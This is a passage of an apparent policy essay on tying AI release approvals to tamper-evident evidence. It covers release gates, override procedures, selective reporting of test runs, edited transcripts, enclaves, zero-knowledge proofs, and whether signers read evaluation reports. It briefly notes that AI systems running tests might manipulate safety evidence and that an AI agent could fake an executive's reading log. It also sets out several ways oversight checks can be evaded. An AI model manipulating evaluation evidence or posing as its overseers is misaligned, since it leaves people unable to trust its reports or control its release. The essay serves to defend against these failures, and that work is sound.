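Anthropic's internal token signing checks less than FlashProve does. It can show whether someone altered an answer between servers, but not which weights produced the answer. Anthropic checks the weights with its separate prototype. By October 2026, the signing had caught one rare, harmless glitch, according to Anthropic. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks methods other than full proofs may be enough. These checks could help Anthropic's staff confirm that a gate was working, but customers would still have to trust the company's account of the results.

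### Who controls the gate

Model M's executive could weaken the gate if they were able to edit its list of required signatures. The security team should therefore run the gate, separately from the people who sign approvals and those responsible for the launch date. Any change to the gate's rules or its list of trusted keys should require two people's consent, as policy changes do at Google, and should go into the outside log.

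The developer could also give an outside examiner one of the keys needed to open the gate. The developer could then never launch without the examiner's help, but a lost key or a slow reply could delay an urgent fix. For most releases, automatically sending the examiner a copy of each gate decision seems enough. The first internal use of a much more capable model may justify requiring the examiner's key.

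### Overrides

Sometimes a developer needs to deploy something without a valid approval. Suppose a fault in Model M's bioweapons filter lets dangerous answers through, and engineers write a corrected filter within an hour. The new configuration has a different hash, so the gate would block the corrected filter until the evaluator had run new tests and everyone had signed again. The gate could also break down.

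Google has an emergency procedure for both situations. A developer sets a flag and gives a reason, and the gate lets the program through. The gate records the reason and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. Without an official way around the gate, staff under pressure would probably find an unofficial one, as Deloitte Canada's auditors did with their computer clocks, and that workaround would leave a much poorer record.

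Wang's exception is narrower. The auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint, and only to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage that a newly trained one could counter. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. This is slower than Google's procedure but harder to abuse, because the developer can't authorise itself.

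Each approach suits a different kind of emergency. Engineers could install a corrected filter under Google's procedure, while new weights should need an outsider's consent, as Wang proposes. Returning to an earlier version needs no override if that version's approval is still valid, which is a good reason to keep an approved version available.

For each override of Model M's gate, two people should sign a record stating the reason, the hash of what they are deploying and the missing evidence. The gate should send this record to the outside log before it loads anything, and the override should expire after, say, 72 hours.

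The developer should also publish how many of its releases use an override. Overrides on one release in 50 would be consistent with emergency use, but 20 in 50 would suggest that approvals are optional. The count should include services that have opted out of the gate and "test" versions that serve real customers, because staff could otherwise keep the number low by relabelling releases. An outside examiner can check the count against the log.

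It is also useful to count how often the gate blocks a launch. If Model M's gate has never blocked one, every release may have had a valid approval, or someone may have forgotten to connect the gate. The security team can find out by trying to launch a small, harmless model without a valid approval.

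## When the bound evidence is selective, weak or false

A hash can reveal whether a file has changed, but not whether its contents are true. If Model M's evaluator had left out the worst results or invented the best ones before closing the evidence at 14:00, the approval would still have passed every check at the release gate.

### Keeping only the best run

AI models don't answer the same way every time, so their scores vary. Model M's approval reports that it completed 4 of 20 cyberattacks. Suppose the test plan blocks release at 5, and the model has a 30% chance of completing each attack. It would average 6 and should fail, but by luck it would score 4 or lower in about 24% of runs. If the evaluator runs the test *k* times and keeps only the lowest score, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.7625^*k*:

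| Number of runs | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 93% |

If the evaluator pooled five runs instead, Model M would have about a 2% chance of passing, because it would have to complete 20 or fewer of 100 attacks. Extra runs make a test more reliable if the evaluator reports them all, but much less reliable if the evaluator reports only some of them. These figures are for attacks that are all equally hard. In practice some are easier than others, which makes scores vary less, so a dishonest evaluator gains less by reporting selectively.

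This can happen without intent to deceive. An evaluator who sees a terrible score may suspect a bug and restart the run, but accept a good score from the same buggy software.

A developer can also pick the highest-scoring of several models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading AI company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would on average have been about two standard deviations too high.

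### Tests that miss the danger

Suppose the evaluator sends Model M 300 requests for help with bioweapons, and it refuses them all. If the model's true rate of dangerous answers were one in 1,000, it would still have a 74% chance of refusing all 300. If the public sent it 100,000 such requests a month, it would give about 100 dangerous answers a month. The test requests may also be too easy to refuse. If they are all single questions in English, the results are weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who keeps trying for a week in several languages.

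Cryptography cannot fix weak evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even after verifying that a model scored below some limit, people must separately analyze whether the limit addresses the real risk. For Model M, outside biologists could review the test plan before testing starts, while the evaluator can still change it.

A good test also becomes weak if the model has seen the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of them. If Model M had learned to refuse those 300 requests in particular, its perfect score would mean very little.

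### Transcripts edited before hashing

Suppose a manager opens a transcript at 13:40 in which Model M gave dangerous advice, replaces the advice with a refusal, and changes the score to match. The evaluator closes the bundle at 14:00 without noticing. The files are consistent with each other, and the root hash covers the false version.

The manager may have had much longer than 20 minutes. If some of the 12 evaluations finished three weeks earlier, their transcripts have been on a shared drive since then. The testing software could shorten this period to seconds by hashing each transcript as soon as it is complete and sending the hash to an outside log. AI systems that run tests or analyse the results could distort them too, and Anthropic warns in its policy that they might manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety.

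### Filling in the form

Model M's bundle must list known limitations, and its approval must give reasons. A program that only checks for empty fields would accept "None identified" as the limitations and "results reviewed, risks acceptable" as the reasons. It would also accept a folder containing 4,000 copies of the same transcript.

Copied files are easy to catch because they have identical hashes in the manifest, though changing one character in each copy would defeat that check. Vague text is harder to deal with, but it helps to ask for statements that somebody could prove wrong. Instead of asking for "known limitations", the form could ask which languages the evaluator tested, how many hours experts spent trying to get around the safeguards, and which tools the model could use. An evaluator can still lie, but can't easily answer these questions with filler.

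### A register of every run

An outside examiner could expose omitted runs by keeping a numbered register. Before each test, the testing software would send the register the evaluation's name and a hash of the model's configuration, and receive the next number. At the end of the run, the software would send a hash of the results, or the reason the run stopped early.

Suppose the register shows 31 runs for Model M. Twelve are in the main results, 15 crashed or stopped for recorded reasons, and four have a recorded start but no recorded end. The examiner can't tell what happened in those four, but can ask for the transcripts and treat a refusal as a bad sign. The numbering should cover every version of Model M, or the developer could test 27 versions and register only the one that scored best.

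The register depends on staff not testing the model outside registered runs. The release gate can help by giving testing machines the key to the weights only after the run has a number. But a researcher with access to Model M for other work could try the 20 cyberattacks on it informally and register a run only if the results were good.

Baker and colleagues suggest detecting undeclared activity by checking whether a data centre's declared uses account for all its computing. This check is meant for projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, so it would probably miss a test that takes an afternoon. Whistleblower programmes, which they also recommend, seem more promising here. These programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden test and how loyal those people are to the company.

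### Results signed by the evaluator

Each evaluator could sign their own results as soon as a run ends. The manager who edits a transcript at 13:40 would then need the evaluator's key to produce a matching signature. An examiner would also know whom to question about a suspicious result.

This works best when the evaluator is an outside laboratory, because the developer can't order it to sign a new version. But a laboratory that wants another contract next year may be reluctant to report bad results, and its signature is useful only if it reports honestly. The developer could also deceive an honest laboratory that tests Model M over the internet by sending it answers from a safer model. The laboratory would then sign an accurate record of the wrong model's behaviour.

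### Tests inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, signs a record of what code ran on what data, so an examiner doesn't have to take the evaluator's word for it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing system built around an enclave. The model's owner and the auditor first check that the enclave is running the agreed software, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and signs a record that links hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. The record then goes into a public log.

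They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To fit the model into memory, they stored its weights as less precise numbers. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, and repeated the tests on ordinary hardware:

| Measure | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | GPU, full-precision model |
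|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General knowledge, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summaries, similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary server and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary server with the GPU. The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. The GPU did better on knowledge and summaries because it ran the more precise model with a larger context size.

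Speed would be a bigger obstacle than money. If Model M were as small as this Llama model and its 16,384 files averaged 1,000 tokens, one enclave would take 103 days to produce them, compared with less than a day on the GPU, and would cost about $950.

Newer hardware removes much of this delay because some GPUs now work with enclaves. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a test environment for AI agents that uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The environment compares each action the agent attempts with a list of permitted ones, blocks any others, and records every attempt in a numbered chain of hashes. The signed records added less than 1% to the running time. For Model M's cyberattack tests, such records would stop anyone from cutting an embarrassing step out of the middle of a transcript.

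Sokolov compares a record signed only by the agent's own software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and a hardware-signed record to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. Sokolov's experiment with a simulated chip tested the method only on an invented outcome, and the measurement used to represent the model didn't come from a real model.

Model M's developer could also run the cyberattack test five times inside an enclave and publish only the best record, which would still carry a genuine signature. The enclave should therefore start only if it has a number from the outside register. It should also hash the full transcripts, since Schnabl and colleagues' system releases only a single overall result.

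*Attestable Audits* requires everyone to trust Amazon, which both makes the hardware and runs the cloud service. Duddu and colleagues rely on Intel and NVIDIA and don't try to defend against someone with physical access to the machine. That is a serious gap if Model M's developer runs the tests in its own data centre. Baker and colleagues consider the security problems of such chip features severe and partly unsolved.

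Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can later choose which record to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but the model's weights could leak if any one of the systems failed.

### Google's double-blind tests

Enclaves can also hide the questions from the developer, which would keep the developer from training Model M on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google had tried this with outside evaluators, including the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

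AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The model and the encrypted prompts were loaded into an enclave on Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model, using its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

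According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which describes the software behind the tests, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or answers. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had used only the old, public GPT-2 model and five rows of a public biology dataset.

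Trask and colleagues published no scores from the Google tests, so their account is evidence that the method is workable but not that the model is safe. They put the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from earlier work rather than their own measurement. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

In principle, the two sides only have to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire against them. But in this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the enclave's record. AVERI also couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement. An examiner who suspected a developer of cheating would want someone else to run the cloud and check the record.

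Hidden tests also create a problem for evidence-bound approvals, because the executive approving Model M's release would be relying on transcripts that nobody at the company is allowed to read. The bundle could contain the transcripts' hashes and a detailed summary signed by the evaluator. The evaluator could show the executive a sample of the transcripts once the test questions in them were no longer in use.

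### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use one to prove a model's test score without revealing its weights:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on how to calculate the score.
2. The developer publishes a commitment that ties it to one set of weights.
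3. The auditor chooses the test texts, when it is too late for the developer to adjust the model.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and sends the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

Model M's developer therefore couldn't report a false score on those texts. Unlike an enclave, this doesn't require trust in a chip maker.

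Liang and colleagues estimated that a proof for a 512-token text would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up timings for separate parts of the calculation, using artificial data, and did not prove a complete evaluation. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 16,384 such texts would take one of their GPUs about 25 days, and leading models are far larger.

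The method also works only for tests that score how the model processes a fixed text, such as the probability it assigns to a particular refusal. Model M's cyberattack test, where the model uses tools and reacts to what it finds, would need a more complicated method. The developer also sees the texts, so the auditor needs new ones each time. The auditor must still trust the mathematics behind the commitments, which rely on elliptic curves. These may be among the methods affected by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

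*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, concluded that proofs of this general kind need more research because they are far too expensive for commercial services running the largest models. They might become practical for release tests sooner, because a public service may have to prove millions of answers a day, while Model M's evaluator needs proofs for several thousand transcripts, once.

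### Whether binding makes weak evidence look strong

A sceptic could argue that binding approvals to evidence makes matters worse. Better tests are expensive and may delay a launch, whereas adding a hash to an approval costs almost nothing. A developer could therefore run 12 poor evaluations, attach a root hash, five signatures and an outside timestamp, and describe the release as "cryptographically verified". Many readers would take this to mean that someone had verified the model's safety.

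In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a model could pass a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy and score below 30% on new data. They warn of a "false sense of security". Liang and colleagues also caution against reading their proofs as a wider guarantee of safety.

The best reply is that bound evidence, if weak, can later count against the people who relied on it, including the executive who signed the approval. Suppose criminals use Model M in a major cyberattack six months after its launch. Without a bound approval, the developer could say that the executive had seen further tests, or that the published summary left out the strongest results. With a bound approval, investigators would have the exact files it cited and could see that the evaluator tried only 20 attacks, that the model completed four of them, and that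 the cybersecurity lead had asked for two more days.

Schnabl and colleagues expect people to use their records in this way. A user could show a regulator that an audit had missed a problem, or the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving it had passed an audit. So a record can also protect the company that made it, which is fair if the audit was good.

This reply is convincing only if someone eventually examines the files. The developer must keep them, an outsider must have the right to see them, and a bad decision must have consequences. Even then, the investigation may come after the harm. The threat of an investigation could also make staff more careful about what they write down. An evaluator who expects to be questioned by a lawyer may mention a doubt to colleagues but leave it out of the limitations file. Specific questions on the form and a register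 of runs limit how much people can leave out, but people can still keep a worry to themselves.

On balance, binding weak evidence seems better than leaving it unbound, provided that the developer describes it accurately. Model M's root hash can support the claim that the evidence has not changed since 14:00, but not the claim that the model is "verified safe".

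## How often people sign what they have not read

The signature on Model M's approval shows that someone used the executive's key on a particular string of bits, but not what the executive saw on the screen, how much they read, or whether they understood it. People often approve documents they haven't read, and sometimes they couldn't have found out what they were signing even if they had tried.

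### What you see is what you sign

When Model M's executive presses "sign", the device signs the bits of the approval file, but the executive sees a page that a different program generated from that file. The signature doesn't guarantee that the page matches the bits.

Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits two of the company's cryptographers, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, with naming the missing guarantee "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. The guarantee requires that the text on the screen is authentic and that nobody can sign a document after someone has tampered with it.

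Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them on a screen. For example, an approval file could contain a small script that displays "1,000 testers" on the day of signing and "all adult users" the next day. The file's bits would not change, so the signature would remain valid.

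*Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* (Soderstrom, 2014) examined a sample of real applications, found that the problem was still open, and proposed having people sign an exact image of the document. Keeping Model M's approval in plain text would also rule out scripts. But the approval refers to the report and the evidence only by their hashes, and nobody can tell by looking at c49d…17fa whether it belongs to the right files, so the executive has to trust a program to check.

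### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit using valid signatures from authorised people. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers altered what those people saw.

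All the signers in the Bybit hack used the same web interface, which the attackers had compromised, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025). The signers replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers controlled, thinking they were authorising a routine transaction. They were signing blind, with no readable description of what the transaction would do except the one on the compromised screen.

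Requiring three signatures gave little protection because all three people relied on the same interface. Model M's approval needs signatures from the executive and four specialists, and it has the same weakness if all five use one signing program. Someone who controlled that program could show them an approval for 1,000 testers while having them sign one for a public launch.

An attack like this seems less likely on a release approval than on a wallet. Few outsiders would profit from it, and colleagues would notice an unexpected public launch within hours. A manager who badly wanted to launch could more easily give the executive a misleading summary.

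### Approving in bulk

Unlike Bybit's signers, who had no accurate text to read, the signers in the US foreclosure scandal of 2010 had the documents in front of them and didn't read them. To take a home through the courts, a lender often had to provide an affidavit, a sworn statement about the debt. Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal*. Neither he nor his team checked the information in the affidavits.

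The ABA Journal put the time available at 1.5 minutes per document, but signing 10,000 documents a month in 40-hour weeks would have left about one minute for each. After Stephan's admission, his employer halted evictions in 23 states.

Other lenders had similar arrangements. In a deposition available from Legal Services of New Jersey, a witness from the bank Chase said eight managers signed about 18,000 documents a month, or 2,250 each. Beth Ann Cottrell, also of Chase, testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she was signing, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

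The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *'Robo-signers' were no experts* reports that a Florida lawyer collected 150 depositions from bank employees who said they had signed documents without reviewing them, and that some of them couldn't define the word "affidavit". The lawyer was defending 3,000 homeowners and had reason to collect the worst examples, so the depositions don't show how common this was.

An executive who approves a few models a year has a very different job from Stephan's. Cottrell's answer is more relevant, because an executive with a large expert staff could give the same answer about Model M. Cottrell's signature was improper because the affidavits claimed personal knowledge. But a release approval could truthfully state that the executive had relied on four named specialists.

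AI coding agents, which write and run programs for people, often ask for permission before running a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

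The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and this may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

Users rejected 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Approving a release is more like approving a plan than a command, since it comes up less often and covers a larger decision. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show how often they would notice a danger.

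### Long documents

Stephan and the coding testers had too many short items to check, whereas Model M's executive has one very long report. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested what people do with long documents by asking 543 participants to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to a blog post by Jeff Sovern.

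On the sign-up page, 74% of users skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken 30 minutes to read at a normal adult speed. They spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken 16 minutes. The terms required users to give the company their first-born child, and 98% of users missed this, according to the International Business Times' *Social media users found signing without reading fine print*.

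The students had almost nothing at stake. They could reasonably assume that no court would enforce an outrageous clause and that other people had accepted the same terms without harm. An executive can't assume either about a dangerous model. But the executive also has much more to read. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, the slowest reading speed used in the study, Model M's report would take 29 hours to read. Eleven minutes is about 0.6% of that, while the students who opened the privacy policy spent about 4% of the time needed to read it.

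US senators had far more at stake in October 2002, when they voted 77 to 23 to authorise war with Iraq. They had access to a classified 92-page National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons. Congressional aides who looked after the copies told The Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

Senators themselves gave a higher number. For *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, The Hill contacted all 69 sitting senators who had voted on the war, as well as former senators. Twenty-two said they had read the whole estimate before voting, and the offices of 38 said the senators had not. The true number may well be below 22, since the war had become unpopular by the time of the survey and admitting to not having read the document was embarrassing.

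The parts that most senators skipped contained important doubts. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* reports that Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, voted against the war and cited the estimate's dissents, which came mainly from the State and Energy departments. The acting head of the CIA later acknowledged that the estimate's "Key Judgments" had not been adequately qualified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

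Haste made matters worse. Such estimates commonly take months, but officials prepared this one in a few weeks because the vote was approaching, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

Of these cases, the Iraq vote is the closest to a release decision. It was rare and grave, the voters had staff to help them, and experts had written a long report with a short summary. But the estimate was classified and therefore awkward to read, each senator was one of 100, and many may have decided for political reasons that no intelligence report would have changed. Model M's executive, by contrast, can open the evaluation report at any time and is personally responsible for the decision.

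### Whether executives would do better

There appear to be no published figures on how often AI executives read the evaluation reports behind their approvals. The two experiments measured how often people miss something, but the participants had little at stake. The stakes were high in the Iraq vote, the foreclosures and the Bybit theft, but these cases are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often people typically sign what they haven't read.

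There are good reasons to expect executives to do better than Anthropic's testers. Executives make few release decisions, so they shouldn't suffer from the fatigue that set in after 50 requests. An executive who signs an approval could lose their career if the model caused a disaster. Executives can also ask the people who ran the tests to explain anything they don't understand, which NameDrop's users couldn't do.

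Each of these advantages has limits. Making few decisions leaves an executive with less practice at reading evaluation results. Concern for reputation can also encourage a quick approval, because everyone sees a missed launch date, while a danger that the executive overlooked may never be discovered. The more capable the staff, the easier it is to assume that one of them would have reported a problem.

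The pressures on the executive are also stronger. Model M's launch was due four hours after the evidence closed, but the evidence takes 29 hours to read. A competitor may be about to release a similar model, and the executive may own shares in the company. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date for GPT-4o before testing began, so any reading they did afterwards was under a deadline.

Most likely, executives usually read a summary, sometimes read the sections on whatever worries them, and rarely read the full report. That would be much better than clicking "quick join", but the decision would depend heavily on the summary.

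### When relying on others is reasonable

An executive can read only a summary without being careless. Most chief executives couldn't judge whether Model M's answer to a question about viruses would help someone make a weapon, but a biologist could, and would probably notice more in an hour than the executive would in a week. The executive might understand less after twenty-nine hours with the full report than after two hours of questioning the four specialists.

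Large organisations couldn't function if their leaders had to check every detail themselves. The judge in a 1992 case about AWA, an Australian company, made this point about directors. He said they could generally trust managers to go through the details and bring important matters to the board. An appeal court later questioned how far he had taken the principle.

Another Australian judge, in a 2002 case, listed considerations that help decide whether reliance is reasonable. They include:

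- whether the task is one that can properly be left to someone else;
- whether the director honestly believes the other person to be trustworthy and competent;
- how risky the transaction is;
- what the director did to check;
- whether anything should have prompted the director to ask questions.

The last consideration matters for Model M because the approval itself records that the cybersecurity lead wanted two more days of testing. The executive might reasonably accept the biologist's summary without going further if nothing in it looks odd, but the dissent makes it much harder to justify doing the same with the cybersecurity results. At a minimum, the executive should read the dissent and talk to the person who wrote it.

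The executive may also know things that the specialists don't. Suppose engineers told the executive last week that the bioweapons filter had failed during internal use, but the biology summary doesn't mention it, perhaps because the biologist never heard about it. Only someone who reads the summary and knows about the failure will notice the omission.

### Where the courts drew the line

The best-known US case on the subject is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, called a board meeting and announced that he had found a buyer for the company. The directors approved the sale after two hours, relying solely on his account of it, according to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*. They had not seen the merger agreement, as Mitchell (2023) notes in *Proceduralism*.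 The court held the directors personally liable for gross negligence.

Delaware law normally protects directors' business decisions from lawsuits, even when they turn out badly. Trans Union's directors lost that protection because they hadn't informed themselves before deciding. Model M's launch approval would closely resemble their decision if the executive had given it after a short talk from the head of product, without opening any document.

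The ruling has less force today. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt charter provisions that remove directors' liability for damages in such cases, and such provisions are now standard. It adds that a Delaware court would now be unlikely to impose liability on the same facts.

Australia's leading case, the Federal Court's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), sets a more demanding standard. The directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that wrongly listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion for an associated company's short-term debts.

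Unlike Trans Union's directors, Centro's had documents and expert advice. Management had assured them that the accounts were correct, and the auditor, PwC, had cleared the accounts. An experienced auditor testified that directors outside management would rarely notice an accounting error of this kind. The directors also pointed out that some of the information the regulator relied on took up two of the more than 1,180 pages in a board pack.

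Justice John Middleton accepted that the directors were intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but still found that they had breached their duties. They had to read the accounts, understand them, and compare them with what they already knew about the company, though they could leave the drafting to others and didn't have to check every figure or know every accounting standard. Several board papers had discussed the debts, so a careful reader could have spotted the contradiction.

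The judge had little sympathy for the complaint about volume. He said a board can control how much information it receives and can take more time if there is a lot to read. He allowed that volume might excuse a failure to read less important documents, but not the accounts.

The consequences were fairly mild. The chief executive paid a A$30,000 penalty, and the chief financial officer was banned from managing companies for two years. The other directors had to pay costs but were not fined or banned, according to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*.

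A more recent Australian judgment was easier on directors who rely on managers. In March 2026 the same court cleared the casino operator Star's non-executive directors, who sat on the board but didn't run the company. They had faced claims that they paid too little attention to money laundering and criminal connections. According to *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* (Furness, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the court found that they could rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to report serious risks, and that neither had done so.

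Justice Michael Lee was also more understanding about long board packs. He wrote that "no rational person can evaluate all this material meaningfully in the time available". According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care*, he described directors as performing a form of triage, in which they read what looks central, scan other parts, and trust that someone would have flagged anything alarming. He still expected directors to engage with the information they received and to control its volume. He also observed that a pack can become an insurance policy for the people who prepare it, because they can later say that the information was in there. Model M's 1,100 pages could protect the people who prepared them in the same way.

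In 2026, however, the court disqualified the chief executive and the general counsel and ordered them to pay penalties, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). The chief executive had argued that he relied on subordinates and on assurances that the company's controls were working. The court rejected this argument because he knew of serious risks and neither acted on them nor told the board. Model M's signer is also an executive, and would probably find it harder than an outside director to use reliance on staff as a defence.

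None of these cases concerned AI or product safety, and they were about duties to the company, not to the public. The Centro ruling also depended on a statute that specifically requires directors to approve the accounts. If only the developer's own rules require a signature, a court might treat a release approval as an ordinary business decision and allow more delegation.

However, the executive would struggle to argue that the report was a minor document, because Model M's approval names the 1,100-page report as the one given to the signer and includes its hash. The outside timestamps would show that the executive had the finished version for no more than 14 minutes before signing, compared with the two hours Trans Union's directors spent on the merger.

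## Ways to make signers read the evidence, and how each can be evaded

Model M's executive could sign within 14 minutes of the evidence closing because no rule required them to take longer. A developer could add rules that make signers more likely to read the evidence, or at least make it harder for them to hide that they didn't. Most of these rules are easy to evade.

### Access logs

A document viewer can record which files the executive opened, when, and for how long. The approval could include a hash of this log, so nobody could add a visit later.

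A log of when the executive had the report open is stronger evidence when it shows they didn't read the report than when it suggests they did. If they never opened it, they can't easily claim to have read it. If it was open for 29 hours, they may have read all 1,100 pages or left it on a screen over the weekend. The log could also be faked by a script that turns a page every 96 seconds, which is a normal reading speed, or by an assistant or AI agent using the executive's login.

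The log can also make honest signers look as if they did nothing, for example if they read a printed copy on a plane or spent two hours questioning the biologist. The software is cheap, but if executives think examiners will judge them by the log, they may scroll through documents when they could be asking questions. The log is therefore most useful for checking a specific claim, such as the executive's statement that they opened the transcripts of the four successful cyberattacks.

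### A minimum interval

The developer could require 48 hours between closing the evidence and signing. Suppose Model M's evidence closed on a Monday, and an outside service timestamped the root hash at 14:01. The approval would then have to contain a public random number published after 14:01 on Wednesday, and the release gate would reject any approval without one.

Some evidence suggests that enforced delay improves decisions. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave serving Chinese judges material designed to make them dislike a defendant. A forced period of deliberation reduced the material's influence on their decisions. But an executive facing a two-day delay can spend it on other work and sign as soon as it ends. The delay may do more good by giving colleagues time to object.

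Staff could evade the rule by closing the bundle early and putting unfinished work in the errata note. The rule also gives honest evaluators a reason to keep quiet about mistakes, since correcting a bug would restart the waiting period. A shorter wait for small corrections, say 12 hours, would reduce that temptation. The main drawback is that the rule delays every release by two days.

### Separate signatures on the worst findings

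Model M's approval could have a separate signature line for each of the most worrying findings. One might state that the model completed 4 of 20 cyberattacks, one short of the level that would block release. Another might state that the cybersecurity lead wanted two more days of testing. Each line would include the hash of the evidence behind it. After an incident, the executive who signed couldn't plausibly claim that nobody had mentioned them.

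How well this measure works depends on who writes the lines. A manager eager to launch could choose trivial findings, or describe the cyberattack result as "within limits". The evaluator should therefore choose the findings and write the lines, and anyone who dissents should be able to add a line.

The list also has to be short. Anthropic's coding testers refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of requests, and an executive with 40 lines to sign might stop reading them too. Five lines would take only a few minutes, but the executive may treat them as a complete list of what could go wrong.

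### Written reasons

The sample approval already includes the executive's reasons. A stricter version would require a full page of reasons citing at least six files by hash, including two that count against release. Software could confirm that the files are in the bundle, and an examiner could read them to see whether they support the argument.

People expect this to work for judges because writing encourages deliberation and written reasons make the writer more accountable, as Katz and Zamir (2025) explain in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. In another of Liu's experiments, judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by their dislike of the defendant than judges who decided straight away.

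A form that puts the box for reasons below the decision encourages people to decide first. Model M's signing software could instead timestamp the executive's reasons before showing the "approve" and "refuse" buttons. This wouldn't help if the executive had already made up their mind before opening the form.

An executive can also ask someone else to write the reasons. Liu tested a similar arrangement, modelled on judges who leave the writing to law clerks, and found that it reinforced the judges' biases.

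Even people who write their own reasons may hide the real ones. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify a biased decision. With 16,384 files to choose from, Model M's executive could easily find four that favour release and two mild ones that don't.

All these experiments tested bias in legal decisions, not whether someone notices a danger in a long report, so they only indirectly support requiring an executive to give written reasons. But an hour of writing is little work for a major release.

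### Questions in writing and in person

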